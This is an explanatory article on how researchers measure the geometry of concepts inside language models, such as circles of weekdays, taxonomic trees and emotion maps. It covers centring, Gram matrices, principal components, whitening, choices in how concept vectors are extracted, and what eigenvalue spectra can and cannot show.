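# Circles, Trees and Emotion Maps in Language Models: How the Geometry of Concepts Is Measured

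## What a shape inside a language model is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One branch treats each list as a point in space and studies how the points are arranged. The points for words with related meanings often form patterns that people recognise, such as a loop of weekdays, branching groups of animals and plants, or something like a map of emotions. These patterns are easy to plot, but working out what we can conclude from a plot is harder and takes several quite different measurements.

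### From text to points

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes a new vector from the one it receives and adds the two together. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model uses a second set of fixed vectors, the unembeddings, to turn this sum into a score for each possible next token.

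An activation is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because some layers move information from one token to another, the activation on "Tuesday" depends on the words before it, and it changes at every layer. Tuesday therefore has no single point until researchers choose the sentences and the layer.

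The individual entries of an activation mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the entries would change but the model would behave exactly as before. A rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors, the angles between them and the distances between points, and these define a shape inside a model.

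### Centring, the Gram matrix and principal components

Here is a toy case, with invented numbers from no real model. Four concepts have activations of three entries each:

- bird (12, 1, 0)
- fish (12, −1, 0)
- tree (8, 0, 1)
- flower (8, 0, −1)

The straight-line distance from bird to fish is 2 and from bird to tree about 4.2, as one would hope. But researchers often compare vectors by angle instead, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. By that measure, bird is slightly more similar to tree (0.989) than to fish (0.986), because all four vectors have a first entry of around 10, and this large shared part mostly determines the angles.

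Centring removes the part that the four vectors have in common by subtracting their average, (10, 0, 0), from each. This leaves bird at (2, 1, 0), fish at (2, −1, 0), tree at (−2, 0, 1) and flower at (−2, 0, −1). The distances between the vectors stay the same, but the cosine is now 0.6 for bird and fish and −0.8 for bird and tree.

The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors, where the inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the centred toy vectors it looks like this:

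| | bird | fish | tree | flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| fish | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| tree | −4 | −4 | 5 | 3 |
| flower | −4 | −4 | 3 | 5 |

Each diagonal entry in the table is a point's squared length. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry where one point's row meets the other's column. For bird and fish, that is 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the distance is 2. Rotating all the points together doesn't change any entry, so the table describes the entire layout without depending on the arbitrary choice of axes.

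Classical multidimensional scaling, a method from the 1950s, works in the other direction, computing a Gram matrix from distances. Choi and Weber (2026) use it in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. The method squares the distances, subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean, adds back the overall mean, and multiplies by −½. In the toy case, the squared distances from bird are 0, 4, 18 and 18, and every row has a mean of 10, so the entry for bird and fish is −½ × (4 − 10 − 10 + 10) = 3, as in the table. The method works on any table of dissimilarities, including one collected from people, so researchers can draw a model's layout and a human one in the same way.

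Principal components can be computed from the same table. The first is the direction along which the points spread most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. In the toy case, the first component puts bird and fish at +2 and tree and flower at −2. The squares of those four positions add up to 16, which is the component's eigenvalue, or the amount of spread along it. (Some authors divide eigenvalues by the number of points, which doesn't affect comparisons between them.) Two more components, one separating bird from fish and the other tree from flower, have an eigenvalue of 2 each. The first component therefore accounts for 16 of 20 units of spread, or 80%. Because the other two have equal eigenvalues, any pair of perpendicular directions in their shared plane would do equally well, so a plotting program that is working correctly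 may still return components that mix the two splits.

The toy example takes its words from *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), which finds the same order in real word vectors, with the broad split first and the fine splits after. Because the paper leaves in the part that all the vectors share, its first component is almost the same for every word, and animals separate from plants only on the second.

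### Three shapes from outside the model

With enough dimensions, a patient researcher can find an appealing pattern in almost any set of points. Researchers therefore prefer to take the expected shape, called the reference geometry, from outside the model. Choi and Weber say they study emotions because psychology provides a ground truth to check against, which most work on the geometry of language models lacks.

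The calendar is the simplest reference, and its distances are undisputed. The distance between two weekdays is the smallest number of steps between them around the week, in either direction. Monday is 1 step from Tuesday and Sunday, and 3 steps from Thursday and Friday, which is the maximum for any pair of days. For months the maximum is 6.

For kinds of things, the usual reference is WordNet, a database of English built at Princeton for use by computer programs. It groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept, and links the sets by their relations (Miller, 1995). The relevant links here run from a concept to a more general one, called its hypernym. For example, a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. Since a noun concept usually has just one hypernym, these links form a hierarchy, or taxonomy, and the distance between two concepts is the number of links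 on the path between them. In a small tree of organisms, bird and fish are two links apart, through animal. Bird and tree are four links apart, because the path goes up through animal to organism, then down through plant.

WordNet's graph isn't strictly a tree, because some concepts have two hypernyms. About 17% of its words also have more than one sense. "Leaf" can mean part of a plant, a sheet of paper or the hinged section of a table, but a model has a single embedding for the token. To get a clean tree to test against, Nava and Wyart had to pick one parent for each concept and discard words with competing senses, so the reference is partly their own construction.

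The circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle, with similar feelings next to each other and opposite feelings across from each other. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) proposes eight positions, 45 degrees apart: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, displeasure, depression, sleepiness and relaxation. The horizontal axis, from pleasant to unpleasant, is now usually called valence. The vertical axis, from sleepy to activated, is called arousal.

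Russell tested the idea on students at the University of British Columbia. In one study, 36 of them placed eight emotion words around a circle, and ten reproduced the predicted order exactly. Russell turned each student's circle into a table of distances and correlated it with the ideal table, which gave correlations from .19 to 1.00, with a median of .80. Those instructions asked for a circle, so the result is evidence only about the order. The next study is better evidence for a circle because its instructions didn't mention one. Another 34 students sorted 28 emotion words into groups of similar feelings, and Russell ran multidimensional scaling on the similarities. The misfit between the data and the map was .288 with one dimension, .073 with two and .053 with three. Two dimensions therefore fit the data nearly as well as three, and the words spread out around the rim of the map. Plotting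 the same 28 words by separate ratings of pleasure and arousal produced almost the same map. Each of the three maps, the two from the sorting tasks and the one from the ratings, accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others.

Russell noted that turning the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs from depression to excitement and the other from distress to contentment, describes the layout equally well. Valence and arousal are therefore convenient names, and the layout doesn't single them out. He also thought a disk or a wheel was a better image than a circle, since moderate feelings would fall towards the middle. The sorting studies measured how students group English words, which is different from measuring what people feel, but it may well be more suitable for comparison with a system trained on text.

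### Why one direction is not enough

The older picture treats concepts in a model as directions rather than shapes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, king minus queen is close to man minus woman. There seemed to be a direction for gender, and adding it to "king" gave a vector near "queen". But the result depended on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions of this kind and below 30% on a larger collection.

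The general form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a plain version, in which every concept has a vector and a hidden state is the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ of the vectors for the concepts present. If this holds, researchers can detect a concept by measuring how far the hidden state extends in the concept's direction. They can also insert the concept by adding some of that direction to the hidden state, which is called steering.

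The seven days of the week fit on a circle, which takes two dimensions, but not on such a line. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are 0.87 apart at one step, 1.56 at two and 1.95 at three, and Sunday is next to Monday. On a line with Monday to Sunday at positions 0 to 6, Sunday is six steps from Monday when it should be one. If each day instead had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, all the days would be equally far apart, and Tuesday would be no closer to Monday than Friday is.

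A tree-shaped taxonomy of animals and plants doesn't fit on a line for a different reason. In the taxonomy, "bird" and "fish" are equally far from "tree", and equally far from "flower". On a line, the only point equally far from two separate points is their midpoint, so "tree" and "flower" would have to share the point midway between "bird" and "fish".

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the first circles of weekdays and months in language models. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, also made this objection precise. A feature that needs two numbers may not be truly two-dimensional, because the numbers might describe two independent facts. In their example, a place has both a latitude and a longitude, but each could have its own direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent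 parts, or into parts that are never active at the same time. A circle is irreducible because, whichever way the axes are turned, knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its height to at most two values.

Engels and colleagues reject less of the older view than their title suggests. They split it into the claim that every representation is one-dimensional, lying along a line, and the claim that a model's state is a sum of a few representations, and they dispute only the first. A ring is compatible with the second claim because it lies in a plane, and vectors in planes can be added just as vectors along lines can.

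Even when a quantity can be read along one direction, the model may not represent it as a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to decide when to break it. A linear probe, which is a formula that reads a quantity off an activation along one direction, recovered the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 where 1 would be perfect. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their spread. The paper explains the curve as a compromise, because one dimension has too little room to keep 150 values apart and 150 perpendicular dimensions would be more than the model needs.

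Lee and colleagues argue that whether the linear representation hypothesis is true is a badly posed question. The strong version, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples, including the weekday circles. The weak version, that some features are directions, can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be counted among the features it doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues propose naming the model, layer, feature and data each time. Claims about rings and trees need the same details. For example, "language models represent weekdays as a circle" doesn't specify the model, layer or data.

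### Four claims that one picture can suggest

A reader who sees the seven weekdays plotted in a ring could draw any of the following different conclusions.

1. The points form the shape.
2. The shape matches a reference geometry.
3. The space between the points has meaning.
4. The model computes with the shape.

A claim that the points form a ring concerns only the vectors, so it could hold even if the days ran Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday around the ring. To match the reference, here the order of the week, the labels must also fall in the right places, and do so more closely than shuffled labels would. Neither result shows what the gaps between the points represent. A spot halfway between Monday and Tuesday could stand for late Monday in the model or for nothing, and seven points on a loop are consistent with both.

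The claim people most often make without evidence is that the model computes with the shape. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which means the information can be read off, from its use, which means later steps depend on it. They find that the literature often conflates the two. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) also makes this distinction, noting that structured information in an activation does not by itself show that the model relies on it for the task.

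A clear shape does not always show how a model does a task. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found the numbers from 0 to 100 laid out in a U, but also found that the U was not causal. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), interventions showed that the model did the task at an earlier layer than the one with the clearest geometry, while the geometry was still forming. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama handles cyclic concepts such as months by base-10 addition, even though a circle seems well suited to them. A shape may also arise without having a purpose in the model. Nava and Wyart argue that the statistics of which words appear near each other are enough to produce a tree-like layout.

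Experiments on the character counter provide evidence about the model's computation that looking at the curve could not. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count, which changed the model's decision about where to break the line. Making the replacement only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the decision. Deleting the subspace seriously impaired the model only where the next token was a line break.

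Interpretability researchers care which claim holds because they want to use these shapes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering relies on the single-direction view, so its reliability depends on where that view fails. On a ring of weekdays, for example, an activation pushed in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday cuts across the inside of the ring instead of passing through Tuesday. Halfway along, it is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no weekday lies. Whether that matters depends on how the rest of the network responds to activations away from the weekday points.

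Someone who monitors a model's internal state for signs of trouble, for instance with an emotion map, needs the readings to reflect something that drives behaviour. If the points merely form a shape that matches a reference, the map may be an accurate picture of a by-product, and the model could act badly without any change in the map. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) describes geometric analyses of how predictions form as fundamentally correlational, and therefore combines them with interventions. Recorded activations are enough to test whether the points form a shape and whether it fits a reference. Showing that a model computes with the shape requires the further step of changing an activation mid-run and observing what happens to the output.

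## Getting one vector for each concept

A concept vector is a single vector that stands for a concept, usually an average of activations with a common mean subtracted. To compute one, researchers choose the words, the sentences around them, the token and layer to read activations from, how to average them and what to subtract. Each choice affects the layout of the vectors, and some of these effects are easy to mistake for effects of meaning.

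### Words and the sentences around them

The months are a convenient set of concepts because there are only twelve and their order is fixed, but "May" is also a verb. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained word embeddings on lower-cased Wikipedia text, with one vector for all uses of a word. The month and the verb therefore shared a vector, and the verb shifted it away from where the month should be. They left May out when computing the principal components so that it wouldn't tilt the axes for the other eleven months.

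There was an independent reason to drop May, which matters because dropping a point just for not fitting the pattern is usually a bad idea. A second experiment supports that reason. Karkada and colleagues also gave the month names to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. When the prompt was only the name, May stayed out of place at every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the activation passed through the layers. The words that clarify the meaning have to come before "May", because later words, as in "May is a month", can't affect the activation on "May".

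How a model splits text into tokens can also distort a layout. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues took the activation on the last token, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. For the US states, the largest component separated two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of their maps. A component that sorts words by spelling or length is usually an artifact of how the vectors were extracted.

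A fixed template such as "The month of the year is ..." keeps everything but the word constant, so subtracting the mean removes whatever the template contributes equally to every vector. However, the layout of the vectors may be specific to that template. Sentences from real text cover more of a word's uses, but the surrounding words then differ from one concept to the next. For example, sentences about Sunday may mention church more often than sentences about Tuesday, and the average vector for Sunday will partly reflect this difference.

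### How far context moves a concept

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how much the template matters. The study used 23 base models, which have had no instruction training, from six families with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. It put each of about 1,000 English words into a neutral template ("Thinking of the following concept: ...") and into five others, which asked about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, and general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five templates minus its activation in the neutral one.

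If a template moved every word by the same vector, centring would remove the shift and the choice of template wouldn't matter. Hu and colleagues found that words' displacements vary around their average with no single direction dominating, as the first principal component accounts for only 7 to 15% of the variance. The average shift is also considerable. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which puts a typical word 38 to 50 degrees from that direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. Centring therefore removes a good part of a template's effect, but leaves the part that differs from word to word.

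The remaining part follows some patterns. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues list results, words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction). These correlations are modest, but they suggest that the template matters more for abstract concepts such as emotions than for concrete ones such as animals.

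Different models respond to a template in similar ways. Hu and colleagues compared layouts with centred kernel alignment, a score computed from two Gram matrices that is 1 when the layouts are identical apart from rotation and scale. When models were given the same contexts, the score stayed above 0.7 at most depths for most pairs. They also used the similarities between displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words would move in three other models. These predictions were better than those from shuffled similarities, which scored near zero. The match between a model's displacements and those of the largest Qwen model correlated more strongly with the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models (r = 0.78), than with its size (r = 0.31, not statistically significant). A layout found with one template will therefore probably reappear in another model given the same template,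 but it may not survive a change of template.

### Stories in place of words

Emotions allow another approach, because a story can show that a character is afraid without using the word "afraid". Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, used such stories to extract emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't release the stories, so Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new stories to the same design and fed them to Gemma 2 27B.

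The design has 171 emotions, 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination, which makes 205,200 stories. A story may not name its own emotion, because the vector might then record only the word. Hollowell read a sample of 300 stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion and that none broke the rule. Every emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, so anything a topic adds equally to all emotions cancels when the mean is subtracted.

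Because there is no single word to read from, the pipeline averages the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the story should have established its emotion. Hollowell's later tests on ordinary text show why relying on one token would be risky. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the token with the strongest response was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word, even though the passage around it usually fitted the emotion. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, instead used only the last token of each passage.

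Which model writes the stories also matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, and extracted vectors from both models on both sets. They correlated the second principal component with human ratings of arousal. The correlation peaked at 0.17 for one model and 0.21 for the other on the Apertus stories, and at 0.45 and 0.41 on the Gemma stories. Since both models' correlations were higher on the Gemma stories, the difference can't come from a model reading its own writing. Hollowell accordingly describes the Gemma vectors as representing emotion as Claude writes it in fiction.

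### The layer

Researchers can fix the layer in advance. Sofroniew and colleagues used one about two-thirds of the way through Claude, so Hollowell chose layer 31 of Gemma's 46 before seeing any results. This prevents researchers from picking whichever layer gives the best results, but the same depth doesn't suit every model. In Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues found almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the layers and a correlation above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, on the Apertus stories, the correlation peaked in the first 40% of the layers and was near zero by layer 18 of 42, so a layer two-thirds of the way through would have missed it.

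Another option is to try every layer and keep the one that best matches the human ratings. In a model with forty layers, the best of the forty correlations will look good partly by luck, so any comparison with shuffled labels has to pick the best layer for each shuffle too.

Jeong avoids the ratings by choosing the layer where the average cosine between the centred emotion vectors is lowest, reasoning that the emotions are most separated there. But centred vectors add up to zero, so if 21 of them have equal lengths, their average cosine is always −1/20, whether they are spread evenly or form two tight clumps at opposite ends. Since −1/20 is also the lowest possible value, the rule mostly selects layers where the vectors have similar lengths.

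Some layers fail more obviously. When Jeong ran Gemma-3 1B in 16-bit arithmetic, the layers from about 12 onward produced invalid numbers. Hollowell had the same problem at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and switched to a 16-bit format that can hold larger numbers.

### Averaging and subtracting

Each of Hollowell's emotion vectors starts as an average over 1,200 stories. If the stories' quirks were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about 35, compared with 3 for the nine stories van der Ben and colleagues used. The real gain is smaller because twelve stories on one topic have a lot in common.

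The researcher then subtracts the grand mean, the average over all 171 emotions, from each emotion's vector. Some pipelines subtract the average for neutral text instead. Every vector then keeps whatever emotional passages have in common, which tends to raise all the cosines between vectors. The choice of average doesn't change the distances between vectors unless the researcher then scales each vector to length 1, as one of Jeong's pipelines does.

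The last step tries to remove variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Hollowell used 500 emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, computed the principal components of Gemma's activations on them, and kept the top components that together explain 50% of the variance. Calling these directions p₁ to p_K, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − … − (v·p_K)p_K

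where v·p is the inner product. In Gemma, this removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors.

Removing the directions along which neutral text varies may also remove differences between the concepts. In the toy example from the previous section, the centred vectors were bird (2, 1, 0), fish (2, −1, 0), tree (−2, 0, 1) and flower (−2, 0, −1). If neutral text varied mainly along the first axis, removing that axis would leave bird at (0, 1, 0), fish at (0, −1, 0) and tree at (0, 0, 1). Bird would then be closer to tree (1.41) than to fish (2), and the split between animals and plants would be gone.

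Comparing results with and without the cleaning is a sensible check, because the step can affect valence and arousal differently. At layer 31, Hollowell found that the cleaning slightly raised the correlations with both. When the same procedure started from Gemma's input embeddings, it raised the valence correlation from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered the arousal correlation from 0.28 to 0.18.

In some models, subtracting a mean isn't enough. Jeong measured the average cosine between activations for twenty unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." It was 0.49 in one version of Mistral 7B and 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, where all the activations point almost the same way. Even after centring, that Gemma model's emotion layout correlated at only about 0.2 with those of every other model, including its own instruction-trained version. Jeong first tried shifting and rescaling the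 table of similarities, then realised that this can't change a correlation, so any correction has to be made to the vectors before computing the similarities.

### Unembedding vectors and whitening

Researchers can avoid most of these choices by using the unembedding vectors, which don't depend on a sentence, a position or a layer. But each token has only one, so all the senses of an ambiguous word share it, and a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own.

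The angles between unembedding vectors are also somewhat arbitrary. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding vector and the final activation. Doubling the component of every unembedding vector along one direction, and halving that component of the final activations, would change the angles but leave all the scores the same.

Whitening is a common remedy. Nava and Wyart apply it to the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B with the formula

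ṽ = Σ^(−1/2) (v − μ)

where μ is the mean of the unembedding vectors for the whole vocabulary and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. In other words, one subtracts the vocabulary mean and divides by the standard deviation along each principal direction. Afterwards the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. The best argument for whitening is that the angles come out the same however someone had stretched the space beforehand. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method, the causal inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v, which aims to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles.

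Whitening changes the angles between the toy vectors. Before whitening, the cosine is 0.6 for bird and fish and −0.8 for bird and tree. If the whole vocabulary has the same mean as the four words and a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the other two, whitening halves each first entry, and the cosines become 0 and −0.5. The two animals are now at right angles, but they are still closer to each other than to the plants.

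Σ should come from a much larger set than the concepts under study. The four toy words have variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.5 along the three axes. Whitening with these values gives every pair a cosine of −0.33, which puts the words at the corners of a regular tetrahedron and erases the hierarchy. The same happens to almost any set with fewer concepts than the space has dimensions.

Even with a large vocabulary, whitening reduces the weight of the directions with the greatest spread, where the toy example has its broadest split. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) works out the effect for image models. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the top 95 of 768 directions carry about two-thirds of the vectors' squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards, which is an equal share for each direction. Whether this is harmful depends on which directions the concepts lie in. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that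 concept directions lie away from the dominant directions of the unembedding vectors in all 17 language models it tested. If so, whitening plausibly helps by giving more weight to the directions with less spread.

The practical evidence on whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a network to break unembedding vectors down into recurring features, and found no coherent meaning in the features unless it whitened the vectors first. Nava and Wyart's conclusions were similar with and without whitening. Activations can also be whitened, and *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes a way to do this using the covariance of activations over all the texts in a study.

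### One model, two recipes

Hollowell cites Jeong for the warning that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to about 0.02 or 0.03. Those figures come from comparing two sets of emotion vectors from the same model. For both sets, the model wrote a text for each emotion, and Jeong took the vectors from its activations on that text. Jeong then listed the cosines between all pairs of emotions in each set and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. It was 0.019 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.033 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is practically no agreement. The recipes differed in eight settings:

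| Setting | One recipe | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per emotion | five | one |
| Texts per prompt | ten | one |
| Choice of next token | always the likeliest | random draw |
| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Token read | middle of the text | last |
| Layer | middle | "best" |
| Chat formatting | on | off |
| Subtracted | neutral average | average of all emotions |

Because all eight differences were introduced together, the result doesn't show which of them matter. Sampling noise may explain much of it. A model that always picks the most likely token will write the same text all ten times it is given the same prompt, so the first recipe has at most five different texts per emotion, and the second has one. Running each recipe again with new prompts would show how consistent its results are. Jeong's text and figure caption are also inconsistent about whether one of the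 recipes stored the model's numbers at reduced precision, which would be a ninth difference.

Smaller changes lowered the correlation less. When only the precision changed, from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the correlation was 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Part of this drop may come from differences in the generated stories, because a rounding difference can change one word and therefore the rest of the story. Replacing the model's own writing with ready-made passages gave correlations of 0.09 for Mistral and 0.36 for Llama.

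Jeong also used one recipe and the same passages on five instruction-trained models, each from a different family, and their layouts correlated with each other at 0.74 to 0.92. Some of that agreement may come from the shared passages. Still, layouts differed far more between two recipes on one model than between the five models under one recipe, so when two published emotion maps differ, the recipe is the first thing to check.

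## What the eigenvalues show

The quickest measurement of a set of concept vectors is how their spread divides among the principal components. The amount of spread along each component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues listed from largest to smallest are called the spectrum. Researchers can compute the spectrum without a reference geometry and without knowing which vector belongs to which concept, so very different layouts can have the same spectrum.

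### Three summaries of a spectrum

A component's variance share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue ratio compares neighbours in the list:

r_k = λ_k / λ_(k+1)

A large r₂, for example, means that the spread drops sharply after the second component. The participation ratio turns the whole list into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

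The participation ratio is 1 if one component has all the spread, and m if m components share it equally. For the toy layout of bird, fish, tree and flower, which has eigenvalues 16, 2 and 2, r₁ is 8, r₂ is 1, and the participation ratio is 20² / (16² + 2² + 2²), or about 1.5. The four points occupy three dimensions, but most of their spread lies along one.

Another way to measure dimensionality is to count the nonzero eigenvalues. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio is more popular because a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the count by a full dimension but hardly changes the ratio. Some papers instead use the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variance shares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the effective rank and the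 participation ratio often agree but can differ when a spectrum has a long tail of small eigenvalues, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail.

Centring removes one dimension, so n concepts have at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. The participation ratio of the seven weekdays therefore can't exceed 6. A value of 5.8 is close to the maximum for seven concepts but far below the limit of 170 for 171 concepts.

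### What a line, a ring and unrelated points predict

Seven evenly spaced points on a line have positions from −3 to 3 after centring. The squares of these positions add up to 28, which is the only non-zero eigenvalue. Mardia and Riley (2021), in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited*, show that points on a straight line always have exactly one non-zero eigenvalue.

Now suppose the seven concepts are unrelated, and every pair has the same similarity s, with 1 on the diagonal of the table. Multiplying the table by any list of seven numbers that add up to zero gives the same list multiplied by 1 − s. Every direction therefore has the same spread, and the table has six equal eigenvalues. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) proves that this layout is optimal for words that are interchangeable in the training text,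 in a simplified model of a network's last layer. The test case in real models is the words fork, knife, plate, cup and glass.

In an ideal ring, the similarity between two days depends only on their calendar distance. Call it s(0) for a day and itself, and s(1), s(2) and s(3) for days that many steps apart. Give day j the position cos(2πkj/7), a wave that goes around the week k times. The days d steps before and after day j contribute

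s(d) [cos(2πk(j − d)/7) + cos(2πk(j + d)/7)] = 2 s(d) cos(2πkd/7) × cos(2πkj/7)

to the product of the table and the wave, so the product is the wave itself multiplied by a constant:

λ_k = s(0) + 2 s(1) cos(2πk/7) + 2 s(2) cos(4πk/7) + 2 s(3) cos(6πk/7)

That constant is an eigenvalue, and the wave is its eigenvector, which lists the concepts' positions along the component. A sine wave with the same k gives the same constant, so the eigenvalues come in equal pairs. Mathematicians call such tables circulant, and Karkada and colleagues use the same property of them. The seven days of the week give three pairs, and the twelve months give five pairs plus a single eigenvalue for the pattern that alternates from month to month.

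For a worked example, take an invented week with similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. For k = 1 the formula gives

1 + 2 × (0.6 × 0.623 − 0.3 × 0.223 − 0.1 × 0.901) = 1.43

and for k = 2 and k = 3 it gives 0.32 and 0.25. (For k = 0 it gives 3, but that is the part all the days share, and centring removes it.) The spectrum is 1.43, 1.43, 0.32, 0.32, 0.25, 0.25. The first ratio is 1, the second is about 4.5, the top two components have 72% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 3.6.

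The participation ratio would be 2 for a flat circle. It differs from 2 here because the similarities between days don't fall off exactly as they do on a circle. The days go around once in the plane of the first two components and twice in the plane of the next two, so the loop bends out of the first plane. A researcher who expects a ring to have exactly two dimensions would wrongly reject this one.

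Lines bend in the same way. Suppose the week doesn't wrap around, so that Monday and Sunday are six steps apart, and days four or more steps apart have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues are then 1.88, 1.15, 0.54, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.23, with no single dominant value. The first component puts the days in order, and the second separates the two ends of the week from the middle, so a plot of the two shows an arch. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derives this arch for data in which only the distances between nearby points are reliable, and finds it in a map of voting records.

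| Seven points | Eigenvalues | r₁ | r₂ | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight line | 28 | – | – | 1 |
| On a flat circle of radius 1 | 3.5, 3.5 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Unrelated, s = 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Invented week, closed | 1.43, 1.43, 0.32, 0.32, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Invented week, cut open | 1.88, 1.15, 0.54, 0.35, 0.28, 0.23 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The closed and open weeks have the same participation ratio to one decimal place, and their top two components together hold similar shares of the variance, 72% for the closed week and 68% for the open one. The best clue to the ring is a pair of equal eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. The equal pair alone is weak evidence, because unrelated points also have equal eigenvalues.

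### Different layouts with the same eigenvalues

Even two equal eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop don't establish that the points form a ring. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the two eigenvalues are 6 and 6. If the months instead form three tight clusters of four, at the corners of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the same circle, the eigenvalues are still 6 and 6, followed by small values from the scatter within the clusters. Four clusters at the corners of a square give the same result, and a round blob of points in a plane gives something close to it. Similarly, one dominant eigenvalue could come from points spaced evenly along a line or from two separate clumps.

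The eigenvalues also contain no information about order, so a ring with the weekdays scrambled has the same spectrum as one in calendar order.

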